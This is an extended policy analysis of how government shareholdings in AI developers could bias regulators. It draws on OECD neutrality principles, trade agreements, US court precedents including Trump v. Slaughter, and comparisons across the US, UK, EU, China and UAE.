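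A government that owned part of every leading developer would have a stronger reason to prevent accidents than the shareholders of any one of them, because a disaster at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC paused licences for companies that had nothing to do with the accident. This is an advantage of Altman's plan for equal stakes, although the plan also makes leniency towards the whole industry more tempting. But owning shares would give the government a financial reason to prevent only accidents bad enough to frighten investors, and an attack on a few hospitals might hardly affect the share price.

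## Fair treatment of the firms the state does not own

If the US government took 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic would have no clear legal right to a regulator with no financial interest in its competitor. The OECD wants governments to treat competitors fairly whoever owns them, but its standard isn't binding. Trade agreements contain a binding duty, but only for industries in which the state owns most of a company or controls it. An American court would probably reject a claim based on the 5% stake alone. Anthropic would have a better case if the same official managed the shares and made regulatory decisions about Anthropic's models, or if OpenAI helped write the rules.

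### Impartial and identical treatment

A regulator is impartial between competitors if its decisions don't depend on who owns them. One way to test this is to imagine that the government owned shares in the other company instead. Suppose the government owns part of OpenAI, and its regulator delays an Anthropic model by two months. The delay was impartial if the regulator would have delayed the same model for as long had the government owned part of Anthropic instead. This is true even if OpenAI's latest model passed its review in two weeks.

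An impartial regulator can therefore treat companies quite differently if, for example, Anthropic's model is better at breaking into computers or Anthropic has had a recent security breach. Identical treatment can also be unfair. Suppose the regulator required every developer to run certain tests in a type of secure data centre that only OpenAI had built. If officials chose that rule because it suited OpenAI, they would not be impartial.

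The test is harder to apply when ownership changes what the regulator knows. Suppose the government had a director on a developer's board who could vouch for the company's security, and the regulator shortened its review as a result. The regulator would have a real reason to worry less, but only because the government was a shareholder. The fairest solution is probably to offer the same short review to any developer that gives inspectors the access the director has.

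### Competitive neutrality

The OECD calls this principle competitive neutrality. Its *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* quotes the definition that ministers adopted in a 2021 recommendation, which calls for a level playing field with respect to a state's "ownership, regulation or activity in the market". The recommendation covers competition law, regulation, public procurement, state support and public service obligations, at every level of government. The definition sets no minimum shareholding, so on a plain reading it would apply to a government that owned 5% of OpenAI, even though the OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises would not.

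The recommendation allows exceptions when public policy requires them. This is sensible, but it leaves a large loophole for AI, because officials can cite national security to defend almost any decision to hold back a model. The toolkit advises officials to look for alternatives that distort competition less. If a rule about secure data centres hurt OpenAI's competitors, for instance, the regulator could let them use a government facility.

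The OECD's guidelines on SOEs are more specific. Under Guideline III.E, a state should not exempt its companies from "the application and enforcement of laws". The OECD extends this to exemptions "in law or in practice", and exemptions in practice are the greater worry with AI. A legislature is unlikely to excuse a part-owned developer from safety tests, but a regulator could quietly skip an inspection or accept a late report. The OECD also acknowledges that regulators can cause "intra-governmental friction" when they bring cases against companies their own government controls.

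Competitive neutrality also protects the state's company. The OECD wants state-owned enterprises to compete without undue advantages or disadvantages, so a regulator should not be harsh on a developer the state partly owns merely to prove its independence.

Under Guideline III.B, competitors who think their rights have been violated should have access to unbiased courts, mediators or arbitrators, and should be able to challenge both the company and the state as its owner. The OECD adds that they should not have to fear "an adverse reaction" from the officials who exercise the state's ownership.

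Protection from retaliation for suing the regulator would be hard to guarantee in AI. A developer that sues over one delayed model will need the same officials to review its next model a few months later. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026 over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of its models. The department's letter cited only national security, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuit affected the decision.

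### The duty in trade agreements

The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, makes part of this standard binding. Under Article 17.5, a government must ensure that any body that regulates a state-owned enterprise uses its discretion "in an impartial manner" toward all the enterprises it regulates, including private ones (Global Affairs Canada, *Consolidated TPP Text*). The United States is not a member of the CPTPP, but it accepted an almost identical duty in its agreement with Canada and Mexico (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement*).

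Neither agreement would apply to a regulator just because its government owned 5% of a developer. The CPTPP counts a company as state-owned if the government directly owns more than half of its capital, controls more than half of the votes through its shareholdings, or can appoint most of the board. The North American agreement adds companies that a government controls through a minority holding. Senator Sanders's bill would give the government exactly half of each company, which is too little to meet the ownership test. But the government could elect most or all of the board at an ordinary company, so the North American duty would probably apply.

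Even where the duty to regulate impartially applies, it may be hard to enforce. A footnote in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018) requires anyone judging a regulator's impartiality to look at its "pattern or practice". One biased delay would therefore not breach the CPTPP. AI regulators make so few decisions that a pattern might take years to appear. The North American agreement has no such footnote, so a single biased decision might be enough to breach it.

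Companies can't enforce the duty themselves. If an American regulator mistreated a Canadian developer, Canada could bring a complaint. If it mistreated Anthropic, an American company, nobody could complain on Anthropic's behalf, because its own government would be the defendant. Both agreements also exclude government procurement from these rules, so they would not cover a defence ministry that preferred to buy from the developer it partly owned.

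### What happened in 2026 without a stake

The US government owned no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when it intervened in their businesses in 2026. These disputes are a useful baseline because state ownership can't have caused them.

| | Supply-chain label on Anthropic | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Pentagon | Commerce Department | White House |
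| When | February | June | June |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | A request |
| Immediate effect | The Pentagon and its contractors could not use Anthropic's tools | Anthropic switched both models off for everyone | OpenAI limited the model to around twenty vetted partners |

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) dates the label to February and records that Anthropic sued on 9 March. The judge struck down the label in August, about five months later. The export controls were temporary. In early July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, Axios reported, and Altman said the process wasn't quite "optimal".

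Anthropic could reasonably complain that it received binding orders while OpenAI received a request. It also lost every user of two models, whereas OpenAI kept its twenty partners. The Commerce Department could reply that the models posed different risks, which may be true, but outsiders can't compare the cases without knowing the department's reasons. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon suggests another possible explanation, that the administration was already angry with the company.

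A 5% stake would give a government another motive to treat companies unequally, and it would give outsiders more reason to suspect decisions that were actually fair. Governments can treat companies unequally without a stake, however, and political hostility may well be a stronger motive than a small shareholding.

Suppose an impartial regulator would delay a model with ambiguous test results half the time, and a regulator that wanted to help a competitor would do so 80% of the time. An observer who initially sees a 10% chance of favouritism should raise this to about 15% after a delay. If the government's shareholding had already raised the observer's initial estimate to 25%, the new figure would be

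(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 35%.

The inputs are invented, but they illustrate why the same delay could damage the regulator's reputation more if the government owned shares in a competitor.

Some of the unfairness would be outside the regulator's control. David Sherman, who works on AI strategy at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Customers might prefer that company even if every official treated its competitors fairly.

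### What a rival could argue in an American court

The US Constitution bars the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law". Judges have long understood this to require that whoever decides a case has no strong financial interest in the result.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction under the prohibition laws. The village mayor who tried the case received $12 in costs from the defendant, and would have received nothing for an acquittal. He had made $696.35 from such cases in less than eight months. The Court held that a judge must not have "a direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in convicting the defendant. The defendant did not have to prove that the mayor was biased, because the financial temptation was enough to overturn the conviction.

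An AI regulator's salary doesn't rise with OpenAI's share price, so *Tumey* alone wouldn't help Anthropic much. *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) is more useful because the mayor kept none of the money. His court's fines and fees supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year, and he was responsible for its finances. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this could also tempt him to convict, and that a possible new trial before another judge didn't solve the problem. The Court distinguished *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), in which the mayor was one of five city commissioners and had little executive power.

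The government would reply that its interest in OpenAI was tiny by comparison. A 2% fall in the company's value would cost a 5% holder $852 million, which is less than 0.02% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year. But the loss would matter far more to an official who managed a fund made up mostly of OpenAI shares than to a tester in another department. The problem in *Ward* was the mayor's combination of jobs, so Anthropic's best target would be an official with a similar combination, such as a commerce secretary who voted the shares and also signed export orders.

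The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980) would be the government's best precedent. A Labor Department official had fined a restaurant company $103,000 for child labour violations, and the law returned such penalties to the agency to cover its enforcement costs. The Court unanimously upheld the arrangement. It saw the official as more like a prosecutor than a judge, because the company could get a completely new hearing before an independent administrative judge. That judge had cut the fine to $18,500. The penalties also came to less than 1% of the agency's budget, and nobody's salary depended on them.

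Two details of *Jerrico* nevertheless favour Anthropic. The Commerce Department's export order took effect at once, without a hearing before an independent judge, so an official who issues such an order looks less like a prosecutor. The Court also left open whether it would rule differently if the money led officials to pursue "particular persons" rather than to enforce the law too eagerly in general. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would have a motive to act against OpenAI's competitors in particular.

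In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped a state board of optometrists in private practice from hearing charges against competitors whose customers they stood to gain. But a disqualifying interest doesn't have to be a direct payment. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a judge had to withdraw because of a litigant's involvement in his election campaign. Anthropic could cite *Caperton* if an official owed a political debt to OpenAI, although officials who make licensing decisions don't have to be as neutral as judges.

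A practical difficulty is that only the federal government can license exports. In *Tumey*, the Court noted that other courts had taken a different view when every available judge had the same interest. A court might well accept that someone in the government has to make these decisions, and require only that the official have nothing to do with the shares.

### The Amtrak case

*Tumey*, *Ward* and *Jerrico* all concern decisions about individuals. Courts tolerate much more bias when an agency writes general rules, so Anthropic would need a different precedent. The closest is *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, a 2016 ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

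Amtrak is a for-profit passenger railway that the federal government controls. Its trains run mostly on tracks owned by freight railways, and they compete with freight trains for space. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, partly to enforce Amtrak's legal priority over freight trains. If they disagreed, either could ask for binding arbitration.

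The D.C. Circuit held that Congress could not let a self-interested company such as Amtrak regulate its competitors, even though the Supreme Court had decided a year earlier that Amtrak was a government body for constitutional purposes. The appeals court relied on *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), which concerned a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for everyone else.

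This seems promising for Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit objected to Amtrak's own role in making the rules. It contrasted Amtrak with ordinary official bodies, which courts presume to be disinterested. In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), the court then removed only the arbitration clause, because without it no standard could take effect unless "a neutral federal agency" approved.

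That agency was the Federal Railroad Administration, which is part of a department whose secretary sits on Amtrak's board. If the court considered the agency neutral, it would hardly disqualify an AI regulator because the government owned 5% of OpenAI. But the freight railways were complaining about Amtrak's power, so the court did not thoroughly examine the agency's own neutrality.

The 2016 ruling would matter more if a part-owned developer helped to write the rules for its competitors. Axios reported in July that Altman had proposed a US-led international forum to set regulatory standards for AI. If OpenAI and other leading developers could use that forum to impose binding tests on newcomers without an agency's approval, the newcomers could rely on *Carter Coal* even if the government owned no shares in those developers.

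The principle is not very controversial. According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, Justice Anthony Kennedy raised essentially this problem when the Amtrak case reached the Supreme Court, and the government's lawyer seemed to accept that giving a company such power over its competitors would be legally doubtful.

Anthropic's constitutional victory over the Pentagon may be a better model for a future lawsuit, since it didn't depend on the government owning a competitor. A developer with evidence of retaliation could sue on similar grounds and cite the government's shares in a competitor as evidence of a further motive.

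### When the regulator holds a rival's test results

Suppose the Commerce Department owned 5% of OpenAI through one office and tested new models through another. Anthropic submits a model five weeks before its planned launch, along with its own confidential safety tests. The testers find that the model is well ahead of anything OpenAI sells, and that it occasionally helps users to break into computers. If the launch would cut OpenAI's value by 3%, the government's shares would lose

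0.03 × $42.6 billion ≈ $1.3 billion.

If the office that manages the shares learned of this, it could sell some of them before the launch or warn OpenAI to bring forward its next model. It might also suggest that the testers spend another two months studying the break-in results.

Anthropic wouldn't know whether any of this had happened, and the suspicion alone could make the public less safe. The government's pre-release review is voluntary, so Anthropic might submit its next model but withhold its internal tests. Those tests are probably the most useful part of a submission, because the developer's staff know where the model is weak.

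An information barrier would deal with the leak. The department could forbid testers to share results with the office that manages the shares, keep the files on separate computer systems, and let an outside auditor check who had opened them. The OECD recommends that SOEs get no better access to data than their competitors, and the same principle makes sense for a company in which the state has a small stake. But a barrier wouldn't stop testers from favouring OpenAI, because the government's shareholding is public knowledge. It also stops working at the first person to whom both offices report, the commerce secretary, who may have good reasons to see a worrying result. Moving the shares to another department would help with this.

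Published criteria would do more to address the extra two months of study. If the regulator had announced beforehand how good a model must be at breaking into computer systems to trigger a delay, and how long the delay would last, Anthropic could compare its results with that threshold and ask whether OpenAI's last model had reached it. The regulator would have to keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass. A second panel could assess the results without seeing the company's name. Criteria can't anticipate every danger, though, and officials could still write them to suit OpenAI.

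If the state held equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, it would lose most of its financial reason to help one against the other. But it would be more tempted to be lenient towards both, and the equal stakes would not help start-ups. Anthropic's secrets would still not be safe, because the office that managed the shares could trade on those secrets.

Judicial review would let Anthropic challenge a delay, but it is slow. The lawsuit over the Pentagon's label took about five months, and a delayed model may lose its lead in that time. A judge can suspend a decision sooner, but needs some evidence that it was unlawful, and the regulator holds most of that evidence. Congress could therefore require the regulator to give written reasons for a delay within days, and do the same for export orders. It could also require the White House to put requests like the one about GPT-5.6 in writing, since a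 company that agrees to an informal request may have no decision to challenge in court.

Recusal means that an official with a conflict of interest leaves a decision to somebody else. It can separate the two jobs that made *Ward* a strong case, though it can't remove the government's interest. An official who negotiated the OpenAI stake or votes the shares should stay out of decisions about OpenAI, and also out of decisions about Anthropic and other competitors, because holding back a competitor's model can help OpenAI as much as approving one of its own.

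The recusal should be automatic. Ohio had a procedure for disqualifying biased judges, but the Supreme Court thought in *Ward* that defendants would have too little protection if they had to prove prejudice in each case. Anthropic would face the same problem if it had to prove what a commerce secretary was thinking. Even an automatic rule has a weakness, because the deputy who takes over the decision normally still works for the secretary and knows what the secretary would like.

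## Whether a regulator can be independent of a government that owns shares

Moving the government's shares to another department changes who manages them, but the same people still run the government. If the US Treasury held 5% of OpenAI and a new agency tested its models, the president would be in charge of both. The Supreme Court made this problem much worse in June 2026 by ruling that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. He can probably now do the same at dozens of similar agencies. Other governments that own shares in AI companies could protect their regulators better, but few have done so.

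### Two offices with one boss

Suppose the president has boasted about the government's shares in OpenAI, and the agency finds that OpenAI's next model is worryingly good at breaking into computers. Even if he doesn't call her, the head of the agency knows that he appointed her and can remove her, so she might ask for a few extra safeguards when she would otherwise have ordered a two-month delay. A cabinet can have the same effect in a parliamentary system, and so can a ruling party. A sceptic could add that a separate agency makes things worse, because the government can say that an "independent" body approved the model.

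The risk that a government will interfere with a separate regulator is serious, but separation makes interference harder. When one office both holds the shares and tests the models, the same official can weigh the share price against the test results without anyone interfering. With two offices, somebody has to make a call, send a memo or fire a person, and somebody else can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. People who have spent years testing models for dangers usually don't like being told to ignore what they found. Iqbal points out that a commerce ministry, a competition authority and a sovereign fund may all represent the same state while pursuing different mandates.

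Separating the state's roles as owner and regulator makes it harder for a government to interfere with the regulator, but doesn't prevent it. A president probably wouldn't interfere to spare OpenAI a two-week delay, but he might if the regulator was about to block the company's main product just before an election.

### Formal and actual independence

A regulator's formal independence is its legal freedom from government instruction, and its actual independence is the freedom it has in practice. The political scientist Martino Maggetti compared regulators in several Western European countries in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Legal protection still seems to help on average, since partly state-owned companies in the telephone studies had a smaller advantage where the rules gave the regulator more independence.

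A regulator's independence depends first on who chooses its members. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, has seven board members. The president of the Republic picks three and the heads of the two houses of parliament pick two each, so no single politician picks a majority.

A fixed term that outlasts the appointing government helps only if the government can't end it early. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak job figures. She had more than two years of a four-year term left, but the law did not protect her from removal. An official who published alarming test results about a company the government partly owned could easily be dismissed in the same way.

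A government can also weaken a regulator by underfunding it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Fees from developers would make such a body less dependent on politicians, but a fee for each approved model could create the same problem as fees on oil leases.

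Some regulators have secure jobs and enough funding but still need permission to act. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies that Congress had made independent to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. Such a review could let a president hold up a rule without firing the regulator who wrote it.

Published reasons and a right of appeal make interference easier to detect, but a developer can hardly appeal against a test result without knowing the standard. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics, or said when companies would start using the framework.

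Strength in one of these protections may not make up for weakness in another. A minister who can fire the regulator over a single decision doesn't need to control its budget, and a regulator who can't be fired may still achieve little with five staff. Protection from removal and the power to decide without approval probably matter most in a dispute over a famous model, because a determined government would first try to fire the regulator or withhold approval. Published reasons are the cheapest protection and the hardest for a government to object to in public.

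### Who owns and who regulates today

The table covers five countries whose governments own shares in AI developers or their suppliers, or have set up a body to buy such shares. The last column shows when each arrangement took its present form.

| Country | Owner | Regulator or tester | Nearest common superior | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department (Intel and others) | Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISSI, both in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | August 2025 |
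| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit, in the technology department | AI Security Institute, in the same department | Technology secretary | 2025 |
| France | Bpifrance (Mistral) | European Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models | None | August 2026 |
| China | Entities backed by the China Internet Investment Fund (a ByteDance subsidiary) | Cyberspace Administration of China | The regulator itself, which co-founded the fund | 2021 |
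| United Arab Emirates | MGX (OpenAI) | Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs both | 2024 |

Britain's arrangement looks a lot like America's. The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit with about £500 million to back British AI companies, and the AI Security Institute tests models from the whole industry. The institute has no power to stop a release, which limits the damage a biased test could do. The bodies with legal powers over AI companies, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, are more independent of ministers. But in January 2025 ministers pushed out that authority's chair because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. They replaced him, at first temporarily, with a former head of Amazon's British business. Parliament could give a future AI regulator much stronger protection, though a later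 majority could repeal it.

China's regulator also decides which chatbots the public can use, and local governments own shares in AI firms alongside the central government. Hangzhou's state funds, for example, invested in the developer Zhipu in 2025. In that case the owner is formally a city and the regulator is a national body, but the Communist Party appoints the leaders of both.

Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The council he chairs is closer to a policy-making body than to a regulator, and the UAE had no general AI law when Abu Dhabi created the council. Like Qatar's stake in Anthropic, the MGX stake creates little conflict in America. The conflict is more direct in the UAE, where Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI models.

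Kalash cites reports that India's government could also take a small stake in an AI developer, Sarvam AI, which has used publicly funded computing power.

### The US Commerce Department

The American entry concerns a chipmaker, but the Commerce Department's reach over AI is much wider. *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department planned to require seven technology companies to hand over equity in return for federal funding. The department also runs export controls and tests new models, and in December 2025 Trump told it to identify state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

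If the Commerce Department held OpenAI shares, the commerce secretary would get credit when the shares rose and would also supervise the people who could make them fall. The owner and regulator roles are close at lower levels of the department too. The department originally put its chip subsidy office, which awarded Intel the grants that later became shares, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISSI is also part of that institute, and the institute's head is CAISSI's acting director.

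In April CAISSI got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Some people welcome this because it might bring the centre more attention and money. It could also reduce the conflict slightly by giving the commerce secretary less influence over the tests. But Trump has said that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testers would be working more closely with the person most likely to want the deal to succeed.

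Moving any AI shares to the Treasury would make the president the lowest-ranking official with authority over both the shares and the regulator. That would be an improvement, because a commerce secretary can follow a stake and a release decision every day, while a president has hundreds of other matters. It would help least with the most important decisions about frontier AI, which tend to reach the president anyway.

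### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress has often tried to make regulators independent of the president by letting him dismiss them only for serious faults. The law that created the FTC limited the grounds to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing her of any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Court sided with him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

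The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses it acts on his behalf and he must be able to dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive power. The Court also said an agency uses that power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A regulator that could stop OpenAI from releasing a model would almost certainly fit this description.

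The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to apply to most commissions with similar powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably one of them. Congress created it to take safety decisions away from an agency that promoted reactors. Trump had already dismissed a member of the commission in June 2025.

In a second case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the limits on removing the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The win was narrow. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court found the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Supporters of an independent AI regulator would struggle to use the exception for historical tradition, since a new agency has no history. Chief Justice Roberts accepted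 that some offices have no executive power, but he gave only the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026).

The ruling also weakens Senator Sanders's plan, because his bill uses the same wording that failed to protect Slaughter to protect the commissioners who would vote the government's AI shares. Supporters could argue that voting shares differs from executing a mandate against private parties, but a court might well disagree, since the bill is meant to change what private companies do. If a court struck down that protection, the government could own half of every large AI company and the president could replace the commissioners who vote its shares.

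Most decisions by most agencies never reach the president, even when he has the power to remove the regulator. But a regulator who knows he can fire her at any time has a reason to avoid surprising him, and stopping a leading model would surprise him.

### What Congress can still do

The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies make decisions, so Congress could still require an AI regulator to publish its criteria and give written reasons for its decisions. Congress can also set the regulator's budget, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee who seems too close to a developer.

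The Congressional Research Service suggests two further options, a quorum and a supermajority. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. The president's party can't approve an OpenAI model by itself. But the president can dismiss the two opposition members, which leaves too few members for the commission to act at all.

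Whether that helps OpenAI depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, a paralysed commission can't stop any release, and a president who wanted to protect the shares would be happy to leave the seats empty. If every model needs approval first, nobody can release anything, including the company the government partly owns, so the president would have a strong reason to fill the seats with people the Senate would accept. A supermajority rule therefore works much better with compulsory approval, although a political quarrel could then stop the whole industry.

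The people who run the tests may keep more protection from removal than the people who lead the agency, because the Court left open whether the president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint. The three dissenting judges expected such open questions to cause "chaos" for courts and agencies, so a tester couldn't safely rely on that protection yet.

Another approach is to insulate the owner. Kalash wants any state stake held in a ring-fenced fund outside the ministry that regulates AI, with limited or suspended voting rights, and the rules enforced by independent regulators. *Slaughter* has made independent enforcement difficult in the United States, but there is a precedent for separating the stake from the regulator. In January 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's majority stake in the insurer AIG into a trust run by three private trustees, partly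 to avoid conflicts with the Federal Reserve's work as a supervisor.

A trust like the one that held the government's AIG shares could vote and sell AI shares without taking instructions from the White House. A president would find it harder to use the shares to pressure a developer, and an official in charge of export controls wouldn't have to answer for the trust's returns. But the president could still dismiss the regulator, and could still boast about the shares because the public would own them. The AIG trust also lasted only about two years before the shares went to the Treasury.

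### Whether the EU solves the problem or moves it

French ministers can't dismiss the officials who enforce the EU's rules on Mistral's models. The European Commission is solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it received its main enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work, and the EU budget pays for it.

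EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. France proposes one of the 27 commissioners, and the European Parliament votes on all of them together. If the French government wanted to help Mistral because Bpifrance owns shares in it, it would have to persuade commissioners who were mostly proposed by other governments. This protects individual decisions far more than the arrangements in any of the other four countries.

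France has much more influence over the rules themselves. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding rules on the most general AI models with codes of conduct. Bpifrance had first invested in Mistral a few months earlier. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, also argued for lighter rules.

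The three governments had a real chance of success. Blocking a law in the Council, where the governments vote, usually takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, so they needed one more country. They accepted binding rules that December, after some concessions. France's shares in Mistral are hard to blame for this episode, because Germany owned none and took the same position. Both countries wanted European developers to catch up with American ones.

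The European commissioner responsible for the AI Office is also supposed to strengthen Europe's technology industry, and the office has staff who promote AI as well as staff who enforce the AI Act. The EU therefore separates Mistral's regulator from its owner, but it doesn't keep regulation separate from promotion, a separation that nuclear law requires.

The European Commission can also become an owner. It already finances the European Innovation Council Fund, which buys shares in European technology start-ups. If that fund or a successor bought part of Mistral, the Commission would have the same conflict of interest as the French government, and no higher authority could take over the cases.

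On balance, the EU solves much of the problem of favouritism in individual decisions and moves much of the rest into law-making and industrial policy. This is still an improvement, because ministers negotiate laws with 26 other governments and the European Parliament, whereas a private request about one model might never become public. National authorities enforce some other parts of the AI Act, which leaves a gap in the protection. In 2025 the French government proposed a directorate of the economy ministry to co-ordinate this work in France, and the economy minister also oversees Bpifrance.

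### Auditors that the companies hire

An outside auditor seems like an obvious way to get a judgment that the government can't influence. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company should have four layers: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

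Under the accord, each company must hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place a month later, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The developers choose the auditors and will presumably pay them, and an auditor could end up checking a company against standards the company wrote. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

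Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another nine years. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, it would cost the auditor on average

0.2 × 9 × $5 million = $9 million.

The figures are invented, but the same problem arose in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a solution. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted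 less.

The results may not carry over completely, since a model's danger is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. Few firms are able to audit a frontier AI developer, so the pool for random selection would also be small. But the same changes would improve the accord cheaply. A levy on all developers could pay for the audits, and a body that holds no shares could assign the auditors.

An auditor's independence matters more when the government owns shares in the company. Both would prefer a clean report, because both could lose money if the auditor found a serious flaw. Even an honest auditor can't stop a release; someone in government has to act on the report. The public should therefore be able to read at least a summary and see when the regulator has ignored the report.

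### Courts, Congress and other regulators

Federal judges are the best protected officials in the American system. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but they normally serve for life and Congress can't cut their pay. The judge who struck down the Pentagon's label on Anthropic did not have to fear for her job. Courts are much less useful when a regulator is too lenient. A rival may sue over a delay to its own model, but people whom a dangerous OpenAI model might harm often lack the legal standing to sue before the harm happens.

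Congress is independent of the president mainly when the other party controls it, as the other party will from January 2027. Committees can then demand documents about the shares and question the officials who approved a model. In Britain and France, the government often has a majority in parliament, which makes such inquiries weaker.

Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. One existing example is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. A similar office for AI could test models and publish the results. It probably couldn't block a release, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official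 whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. But if the office publicly warned about a model, it would be harder for the president's regulator to approve that model without an explanation.

The president can't dismiss state regulators. California's elected attorney general, for example, can enforce the state's 2025 law requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the publicity would do more harm than the fine to a company worth $852 billion. California also has a financial interest in these developers, because it taxes the gains their employees make when they sell their shares. Congress can override state law, and it might be more inclined to do so if it had promised voters a dividend from AI shares.

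The British AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office have no reason to protect an American government's investment, because their own governments pay and appoint their staff. The AI Office could restrict an OpenAI model in Europe after American officials had approved it, which would at least alert American users. But OpenAI could release the model only in the United States, and the American government might treat the restriction as an attack on its own property. Foreign regulators may also favor their own countries' companies. Their assessments are still useful as a second opinion, particularly if several regulators agree.

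### Democratic control

A regulator who can't be fired may also ignore what voters want. If she delayed a model that could help doctors, patients harmed by the delay couldn't vote her out. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wanted officials to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". On this view, the president should be able to fire a regulator who gets the balance between safety and growth wrong, because the president can lose an election over the mistake.

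The objection is strongest when the regulator decides what society should value. Economists who study central banks distinguish between independence in choosing goals and independence in choosing how to meet them. An elected parliament can set a central bank's inflation target and leave interest rates to the bank. It could also set a limit on acceptable risk from AI and leave the regulator to judge whether a particular model exceeds that limit. Parliament could change the limit at any time, but a minister couldn't overrule the regulator's decision about one company.

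The division between legislature and regulator is less clear for AI than for inflation. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, whereas a law that forbids "unreasonable risk" leaves most of the hard choices to the regulator. The legislature would have to revisit the rules often, and unelected officials would still make some of the value judgments.

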